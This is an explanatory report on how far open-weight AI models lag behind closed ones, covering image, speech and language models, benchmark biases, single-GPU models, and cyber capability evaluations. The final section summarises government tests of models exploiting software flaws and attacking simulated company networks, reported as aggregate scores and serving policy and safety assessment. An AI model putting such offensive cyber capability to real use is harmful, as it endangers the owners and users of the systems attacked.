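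Computing power was a smaller obstacle than it had been for GPT-3. Wortsman and his colleagues trained G/14 on 512 to 760 A100 chips, depending on how many were free, and showed it 32 billion image-caption pairs, counting repeats. At the speeds Wortsman reports, this main phase needed 11 to 15 days of continuous training. Stability AI, a start-up that sponsored several open projects, paid for the training.

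After the main phase, the model scored 79.07%, short of the team's goal of 80%. Three further runs with different settings raised the score to 79.43%, 79.45% and 79.2%. The team then averaged the weights of these three models, a technique called a model soup, and the combined model scored 80.1%. The averaging took almost no computing, but by Wortsman's figures the three runs used 512 chips for about a week, nearly half the computing of the main phase.

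Better training methods could not fully make up for the lack of Google's data. Bolya and colleagues tested a series of changes while holding data and compute fixed. Five of them, including larger batches and a final stage with larger images, together raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and the average over the six tests by 5.0. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better methods improve performance on its harder variants. This is consistent with how the lag developed, since open developers could improve their methods by reading papers and running experiments but had no access to JFT-3B. Meta eventually overtook CoCa on the six-test average using 5.4 billion publicly available image-text pairs.

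### Whisper

OpenAI published Whisper's paper, code and weights together in September 2022. The model splits a recording into 30-second pieces and converts each into a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. An encoder processes the chart, and a decoder writes the text one token at a time. Markers at the start of the text specify the language of the speech and whether to transcribe it or translate it into English. The largest original version has 1.55 billion weights, few enough for it to run on a good home computer.

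The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

OpenAI compared Whisper with four commercial services on seven sets of long recordings, and Whisper made fewer errors, such as wrong or missing words, on most of them. If OpenAI's own comparison is right, open transcription did not lag behind the frontier when Whisper was released. But in March 2023 Google described a closed speech model with results equal to or better than Whisper's in many languages.

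OpenAI published Whisper's weights, but others could not use them to build their own Whisper because it did not release the training data or the code used to collect the data and train the model. The data consisted of 680,000 hours of speech from the internet, with transcripts or translations. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data*, describe three consequences. Researchers cannot tell whether a test recording was in the training data, which would inflate the model's score. They also cannot study how the model's abilities developed during training or, if it performs worse for some groups of speakers, trace the problem to the data.

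### The attempt to rebuild Whisper

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to reproduce Whisper's whole training process with public data. They published the result, OWSM (Open Whisper-style Speech Model), in September 2023, a year after Whisper. They combined the training portions of more than two dozen public speech collections. The third version had 180,000 hours of speech, about a quarter as much as OpenAI had used, though it covered 151 languages compared with Whisper's 99. The gap was wider for English, with 73,000 hours against Whisper's 438,000.

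OWSM's third version has the same basic design as Whisper's medium version. Their word error rates on eight English tests were:

| Test | Whisper medium | OWSM v3 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear audiobook recordings | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder audiobook recordings | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| TED-LIUM, lectures | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament speeches | 7.6% | 9.2% |
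| Common Voice, sentences read by volunteers | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| FLEURS, sentences read aloud | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| WSJ, newspaper text read aloud | 2.9% | 13.4% |

OWSM does better on four tests and worse on four. The WSJ result probably makes it look weaker than it is. Peng and colleagues attribute that result to inconsistent capitals and punctuation in the training data. The WSJ transcripts are in capitals, and OWSM mostly produces capitals for WSJ recordings, but very little of its training text was in capitals.

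The other results probably overstate how well OWSM performs relative to Whisper. OWSM was trained on the training portions of the collections that all eight tests come from, so it had already seen similar recordings and transcripts. OpenAI says Whisper had no such training, but outsiders cannot check this because the data are secret. When Peng and colleagues tested the models on whole lectures instead of short clips, Whisper medium had an error rate of 3.8% and OWSM v3 had 9.2%.

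Results in other languages show how much accuracy depended on training data. For Polish, OWSM trained on about 300 hours of speech and had an error rate of 37%, while Whisper trained on 4,300 hours and had an error rate of 6.8%. For Chinese, OWSM trained on 16,000 hours to Whisper's 23,000 and made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper, although its training data again included material from the same collection as the test.

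The third version took about ten days on 64 A100 chips, far less than EleutherAI needed for GPT-NeoX-20B, so computing was not the main difficulty. But the team lacked the resources for several attempts, and it had to work out much of what OpenAI had left out of its paper. Training went poorly until the researchers gave the model a second objective for transcription. They also halved the number of time steps per recording to save memory, and started the third version from the finished weights of the second. Like Meta's engineers, they had to restart runs by hand after failures.

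Peng and colleagues said that their aim was to make the process open to study, and did not claim to have matched Whisper. People who wanted to transcribe interviews could use Whisper as soon as it was released, but those who wanted to rebuild it had to wait more than a year. The Allen Institute for AI came closer to matching it in August 2025, almost three years after Whisper's release. Its OLMoASR, trained on public data, had error rates only slightly higher than those of Whisper's medium English version.

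Open-weight speech models have remained competitive since. In mid-2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen-2.5B led Hugging Face's public ranking for English with an average error rate of 5.6%, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3. The ranking uses mostly short, clear recordings, so it is weak evidence about noisy meetings or less common languages. It also does not record when a closed service first reached a given error rate, so it cannot show how many months open models trail closed ones.

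### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced its first image generator, DALL-E, on the same day as CLIP but did not publish the full model. In April 2022 it presented DALL-E 2, which produced far more convincing images from written descriptions. At first, people could use it only through OpenAI's website; Solaiman records that API access followed seven months later. Google announced a rival, Imagen, in May 2022 and kept it entirely closed.

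Stable Diffusion, which grew out of research at LMU Munich with sponsorship from Stability AI, became available for download on 22 August 2022, four and a half months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Its weights had leaked earlier that month, but this hardly changes the lag. Programmers could run Stable Diffusion on their own machines more than two months before they could use DALL-E 2 through an API.

Three things allowed the group to move so quickly. First, its method needed less computation. Like DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges, but it does this on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. Training took about 150,000 hours of A100 time, less than the main phase of G/14. Second, the group could use LAION's public collection of images and captions. Third, it could interpret the user's description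 with the text half of CLIP's ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had released that January.

By releasing CLIP, OpenAI thus shortened DALL-E 2's lead. Outsiders had already used CLIP to generate images from text before DALL-E 2 existed. VQGAN-CLIP, made by people connected with EleutherAI, adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as a good match for the description. Phang and colleagues recall that its public version attracted many users who made improved variants.

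The figure of four and a half months holds only if the two generators were equally good, which no agreed test established in 2022. Both could turn an ordinary sentence into a convincing picture, but people disagreed about which did it better. Comparing them with Imagen was even harder because the public saw only the pictures that Google chose. Solaiman notes that developers of closed generators sometimes show only animals or human silhouettes, so viewers learn little about how a model depicts people. The lag was 19 months if counted from the first DALL-E, which is closer to the two years that Latent Space suggested.

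### What brought the lag close to zero

The lag was shortest where the company with the best model published it in full. OpenAI did this with Whisper, and Nvidia did it with StyleGAN after a few months. With CLIP, OpenAI published the method and the small versions at once but held back the best version, so no model at that level was openly available for more than a year.

Neither the company nor the period determines whether a model is openly released. OpenAI published CLIP and withheld DALL-E on the same day. Google withheld BASIC and CoCa but published SigLIP 2 three years later. Fear of misuse doesn't fully explain these decisions either, because Nvidia kept releasing new generations of StyleGAN after Facebook exposed the network of generated faces.

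What the companies sold is a better explanation, although this is an inference. StyleGAN needs Nvidia's chips, so every user was a potential customer. OpenAI did not sell transcription when it released Whisper, but it was already selling access to GPT-3. It began charging for hosted transcription in 2023, and the transcription models it introduced in March 2025 are available only through its API.

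When the leader kept its model closed, outsiders took four and a half months to catch up in image generation, 14 months to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet and more than three years to reach 85%. They caught up quickly when the method was public, the data were on the open web and one sponsor could pay for the computing, but slowly when the leader's advantage lay in data that nobody else had.

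## Open language models since 2023: how far behind they are now

Open-weight language models took 16 months to match GPT-4. In 2026, the best of them trailed closed models by about five or six months on broad sets of tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Running these models takes a data centre, or at least several very expensive chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single graphics card were six to twelve months behind the frontier.

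### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

TIME reported a gap of 16 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024.

Llama's advantage over GPT-4 varied widely between tests. Matuschak's personal note *LLaMa* (2024) lists a score of 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about two points more than GPT-4. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, it scored 89.0%, 22 points more than GPT-4. Few people would have called the smallest Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, a better model than GPT-4, but it also scored higher on HumanEval.

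On some tests, open models matched GPT-4 earlier. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%. But DeepSeek-V2 had already scored 42% in May 2024, so on this test open models lagged that version of GPT-4 by at most 11 months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size.

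All these figures start from the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training much earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the end of training 218 days before release, or about 8 August 2022. Llama 3.1 405B came out 715 days after that date, or 23 and a half months. "A year or two" therefore fairly describes the GPT-4 lag from either starting point.

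### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Many people took this as proof that open-weight models had almost caught up.

Whether R1 had really matched OpenAI's model depends on the test:

| Test | Open-weight model that caught up | Time since o1-preview |
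|---|---|---|
| Some standard benchmarks | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| SemiAnalysis's combined score | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | None by August 2025 | More than 11 months |

Cloutier and colleagues combined several tests into one score and set the best model of the period to 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version, R1-0528, which scored 78.

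WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. For each one, a model studies the data and writes a program to solve it. It gets five attempts per run, and the best one counts. The test's developers reported the results in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, a lag similar to that on the other tests. But DeepSeek's R1 fell short of o1-preview, and R1-0528 was better but still behind o1. By August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had roughly reached DeepSeek's level without passing it. The developers concluded that the gap was not shrinking, but called this tentative because it rested on so few models.

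On the ECI, the lag behind the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, was intermediate. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, o1 scores 142.83 and R1-0528 scores 142.19, too close to rank. An updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released on 25 July 2025, was clearly ahead of both with 145.81. Open models therefore trailed o1 by between five and a half and seven and a half months, depending on whether a near tie counts as catching up.

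R1 was much better than any earlier open-weight model, and on some benchmarks it equaled a closed model only four months old. But taking 4.3 months as the general lag in early 2025 means relying on the tests on which R1 did best.

### The leading models of 2025 and 2026

After R1, Chinese companies released most of the strongest open-weight models. The main matches since 2023, with the scores that support them, are:

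| Closed model | Open-weight model | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | MMLU: 86.4% and 88.6% | 16 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | SemiAnalysis: 95.5 and 94.1 | 7.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | SemiAnalysis: 78 for the open-weight model | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | SemiAnalysis: 56.3 for the open-weight model | 4.8 months |
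| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | SemiAnalysis: 72.4 for the open-weight model | 6 months |

The SemiAnalysis scores come from three sets of tests, so a 78 from 2025 is not comparable with a 72.4 from 2026. Cloutier and colleagues changed the tests because companies learn to do well on any popular benchmark, which then no longer separates good models from better ones. They used school mathematics, general knowledge and short programs for 2022 to 2024, harder mathematics and expert questions for the reasoning models, and long tasks such as software engineering and web research for the models since late 2025. They ran most of the tests themselves.

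Progress among open-weight models was uneven. Qwen3-235B scored 145.81 on the ECI in July 2025, and open-weight models barely improved on that through December, when DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.46. Over roughly the same months, the closed-model record rose from 150.00 (GPT-5) to 154.19 (GPT-5.2 Pro). The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from about 4 points in August to almost 8 in December. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 then raised the open-weight record by 5 points in under five months, while OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

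Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. That conclusion is based on only three periods and depends on which closed model each period is measured from. They start the third period with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts regarded it as the first reliable agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on their own tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months in the previous period to 6, a drop of less than a third.

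By August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, less than two and a half months after Fable 5 went on sale. On these tests, the lag behind Fable 5 was shorter than any other in the table. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed part of this mismatch to the products Anthropic had built around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and much of the rest to the limits of benchmarks.

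### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

In May 2026 the WeirdML team published a broader comparison. It covered 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and produced about 110 measurements of the lag. Open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones.

The team set a series of scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each score, they measured the lag between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. They assigned each lag to the date of the open-weight model and drew a smooth curve through the results.

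A benchmark that has not tested every important model can give a misleading date. If it never tested the first open-weight model capable of scoring 40%, for example, the measured lag will be too long. The team therefore excluded a measurement if an untested model would probably have changed it much. Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, made most of these judgements, and the team overruled it in some cases where it had been too strict. The team published the data and the reasons for each choice, but another group might have kept different measurements.

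On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then grew. This seems to contradict SemiAnalysis's finding that open-weight models are catching up faster, mostly because the two analyses treat R1 differently. The WeirdML team gave R1 credit for each score it reached, including those that o1-preview had reached only 4.3 months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues counted open-weight models as caught up only when one matched OpenAI's on the whole set of tests, which happened in May 2025. The estimates for 2026 are close, at 4.8 to 6 months on SemiAnalysis's tests and 4 to 6 months on the 17-benchmark study's public ones.

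The trend since early 2025 is therefore uncertain. But the difference between public and private benchmarks is large and appears in data that do not overlap, so a lag computed entirely or mostly from public tests is probably too short.

Two narrower comparisons also give lags longer than four months. In September 2026 Epoch AI published results from a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that average rate, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points.

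The other is Epoch AI's comparison of countries, which found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Because the leading open-weight models now mostly come from China, this is a useful check on the shortest estimates. However, the average includes 2023, when Chinese developers were further behind.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

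Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days earlier. This lag of about six months matches what SemiAnalysis found for the same pair of models.

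CAISI's estimate uses a simple form of item response theory, the method behind the ECI. The probability that model i solves task j is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then compared the models' abilities.

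The individual results reveal how much the choice of test matters. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other tests in this selection are public:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
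| FrontierScience, olympiad science problems | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

All four models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it is almost useless for measuring the lag. The two programming tests are more informative. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one.

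Part of that contrast could arise because scores on the public test are closer to 100%, where differences shrink. Comparing the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, corrects for this, and most of the contrast remains. The odds for GPT-5.5 were 1.4 times as high as those for GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and five times as high on PortBench.

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months before GLM-5.2, so by that account the lag in coding was less than two months. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old, though it accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

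yaroslavvb calculated that the same model was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Estimates for GLM-5.2 range from under two months to six, and the longest come from the two groups that ran most or all of the tests themselves. Even six months may be an underestimate, because most of the tests behind CAISI's overall figure are public.

### Training towards the tests

A developer can raise a model's score on a popular benchmark, without improving it as much at other work, by training it on similar problems or failing to remove the benchmark's own questions from the training data. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its four-month average probably understates the lag.

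The WeirdML team thinks the effect goes beyond public tests. Developers also train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, including private benchmarks, because tasks whose answers a computer can check suit both training and testing. Large closed developers have more paying business customers, and so more evidence of where their models fail in real work. The team therefore expects the lag in real work to be longer than eight to ten months, but calls this speculation.

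In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, calls it naive and wrong to attribute the leading Chinese developers' success solely to their focus on benchmarks. He assumes they do focus on benchmarks slightly more than American developers, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he points to many obscure benchmarks on which open-weight models do unexpectedly well, which is hard to explain if their developers trained only for the famous ones.

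Closed models can also do better on tests than in actual use. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but which few people used for agents. Similarly, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, yet many users found Opus the better agent.

Private benchmarks have faults too, and some of these can make the lag look too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. The questions for the two ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks are only partly private, because testers must send them to closed models through the companies' APIs. If either kind of exposure helped closed models, they reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured from those dates is too long.

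The private benchmarks may also test different things from the public ones. In the 17-benchmark study, every reasoning benchmark was private, so the team could not tell whether open-weight models did worse because the questions were secret or because they required more reasoning. PortBench has the same weakness, since rewriting a whole program is a different task from repairing a fault.

Some evidence suggests that the gap depends on the kind of task. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 tasks in the analysis of brain scans. When the instructions laid out the method, the best closed model scored 0.994 and the best open-weight model 0.845. When the models had to choose the method themselves, the scores were 0.949 and 0.658. The gap almost doubled, from 0.149 to 0.291, on the same tasks. Training towards a known test would not obviously produce this result. The researchers ran the open-weight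 models on their own machines and left out the largest ones, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how far open models trail the frontier, but its growth under vaguer instructions is still informative.

Other tests show almost no gap. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on steps in detecting cyberattacks. On each measure, the best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking also depended on the scoring method. For one step, the median open-weight model led 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's original scoring but trailed 0.63 to 0.70 under the paper's own scoring.

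Open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Training towards tests probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has measured how much. A range of six to ten months allows for this effect better than either estimate alone. Lambert finds open-weight models less robust in use. He has to restart long tasks more often with them than with Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding tools, and he expects open developers to struggle with newer work in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data are harder to get.

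### Other biases in the estimates

Epoch AI's other reason for a longer true lag is that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons. Companies also still wait before selling finished models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5. A delay that long would turn a six-month lag into one of almost ten months.

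The correction applies only to comparisons with laboratories' internal models, and its size varies by model, so adding 114 days to every estimate would be wrong. Open-weight developers also hold back finished models, but that does not shorten the public's wait.

Faulty hosting, by contrast, makes the lag look too long. Researchers have to test a closed model through its developer's service, but many companies host open-weight models. Researchers with private test questions often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and choose a host that promises not to keep the data. If the host has set up the model badly or compressed it too far, the model gives worse answers than its weights are capable of. The WeirdML team says that it, METR and Epoch AI have all used outside hosts for private tests. Comparing several hosts catches only some of the faults, because they can be subtle.

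CAISI avoided the problem of poor hosting by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It used a compressed version, which appears to be the one Z.ai offers to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. Poor hosting therefore cannot easily explain the six-month gap CAISI found, or GLM-5.2's low score on PortBench. It could explain some of the eight-to-ten-month gap in the 17-benchmark study.

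Testers can also underestimate an open-weight model by using the wrong set-up. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, requires suitable instructions, tools and settings, which differ between models. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a short instruction, recommended by Z.ai, that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower, which would have made GLM-5.2 look clearly worse than its rivals on tests where the leading models are within a few points of one another. Testers who use one standard set-up for every model risk errors of this kind, and they are more likely to know which set-up suits the famous closed models.

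CAISI gave every model the same basic agent program, but customers get a closed model together with tools its developer built for it, such as Claude Code. The test therefore makes the lag look shorter than it is for users. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, to measure their full ability. The public cannot do this, so on tasks the filters block, ordinary users may get less from a closed model than its score suggests.

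Testing more closed models than open-weight ones also makes the lag look longer. The first model to reach a given score often does so partly by chance, and a benchmark that tests 30 closed models and 10 open-weight ones gives the closed group more chances to get there early. The WeirdML team acknowledges this bias, but nobody has estimated its size for these 17 benchmarks.

The biases point in both directions. Ten months may be too long an estimate for models already on sale, because of poor hosting, weak elicitation and luck. Four months is probably too short, given unreleased models and training towards tests. The best-supported single estimate for general ability in mid-2026 is about six months behind the models on sale, because CAISI and SemiAnalysis reached it with different tests and CAISI controlled the hosting itself. A lag of a year or more is now unusual in broad comparisons of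 released models, but still possible for individual skills.

### The lag on a single graphics card

These estimates concern models that few people can run at home. Even compressed to about half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 48 NVIDIA RTX 5090 cards, the most powerful gaming cards the company sold in 2025. Running a model privately on one computer requires a much smaller model.

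In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far such models trailed the frontier. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on one card:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes, the unit Epoch AI used. A text of about 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 gibibytes of working memory, and the software takes another 2, which leaves about 21 gibibytes for the weights. At 0.54 bytes per weight, a typical figure for compressed models, the card can hold about 40 billion weights. The previous card, the RTX 4090, could hold about 27 billion.

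Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models under the limit and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the two lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by human users | 12.4 months |

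A single case agrees with the figure for GPQA Diamond. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025, a little over seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. A much smaller model, a version of Xiaomi's MiMo with 7.8 billion weights, scored 60.6% in June 2025, less than nine months after OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level.

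The longer lag in the user votes suggests that the other three figures may understate the gap. Small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI expects the lag in real use to be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest. However, the votes also show small models improving faster than the frontier, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

The limit of 40 billion weights holds only for fairly short texts. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 gibibytes. That leaves only about 13 gibibytes for the weights, enough for a model with roughly 25 billion, so EXAONE 4.0 would no longer fit. A user can move part of a model into the computer's ordinary memory or compress it further, but this makes the model somewhat slower or its answers somewhat worse.

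Epoch AI has not repeated this study, but the ECI can be used to make a rough estimate for 2026. On 25 February, Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights. By the same arithmetic, a compressed copy would fit on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI's table lists the hosted version at 144.88, below OpenAI's o3 at 147.27, which had been on sale for ten months. The lag was therefore at least ten months, compared with about six and a half for Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model of any size that day. The lag for one card was probably longer, because a compressed copy may be worse than the hosted version.

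Small models have improved greatly on older, easier tasks. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, compared scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights scored 15% in July 2023. In May 2026, IBM's Granite with 8 billion weights scored 93%, close to the 96% that the best models had reached by late 2024. People who need only that level of ability can already get it from a model that runs on one graphics card.

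## The lag in cyber capabilities

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber capabilities, the skills needed to find weaknesses in software and break into computer networks. By October no open-weight model had clearly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two closed models that set new records in April. Nobody appears to have made a comparable measurement for biology.

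### Why a general average can mislead

A government worried about one dangerous capability needs to know when open-weight models will have it. A general index is a poor guide to that date, because high scores in one subject can offset low scores in another. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's three tests of school competition mathematics. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.

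The cyber lag can be shorter or longer than the general lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to a closed model six months older, but in cyber ability to one only four months older. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the reverse, with an average general lag of four months but a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Policymakers therefore cannot estimate the cyber lag by adding a fixed number of months to the general one.

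General scores are still somewhat useful as a warning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the regulation of offensive AI, reports AISI's suggestion that cyber skill may be a by-product of wider gains in reasoning, coding and the ability to work alone. If so, an open-weight model that makes a large general advance has probably improved at cyber too, but only direct tests can show by how much.

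### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, website security and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of cybersecurity | 18 |
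| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), puts the gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 at 4.3 months. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which was five months older, although Clark places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the earlier GPT-5.

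AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It used internal tests and has not published the scores, so outsiders cannot check how much of the improvement is real. For its 2026 result, AISI had chosen 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it checked that result using all 96 tasks and allowing 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

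AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier. AISI's headline range of four to seven months is therefore probably too short for V4-Pro on this test.

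AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it tested GLM-5.2 on three sets of problems. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better on short, well-defined tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research.

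At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so the real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, one Opus run cost about as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro, but repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

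AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

### CAISI's benchmarks and the time-horizon study

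CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. It fitted a separate ability score for cyber, using two current benchmarks and two older ones. The current ones are ExploitBench, with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and CTF-Archive, which draws on 285 difficult security puzzles.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
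| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, hardest set | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

AISI and CAISI used different tests and ran GLM-5.2 on different servers, so their agreement is good evidence that it was about four months behind on short tasks. It was still far behind the best closed models when it was released in June, because it matched a model from February and closed models had improved greatly since then.

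An earlier study by Lyptus Research compared models by time horizon instead of scores. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a copy of an issue of Clark's newsletter, ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks would take. The study covered models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

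The time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. With steady doubling, the lag translates directly into task length:

open-weight horizon / frontier horizon = 2^(−lag / doubling time)

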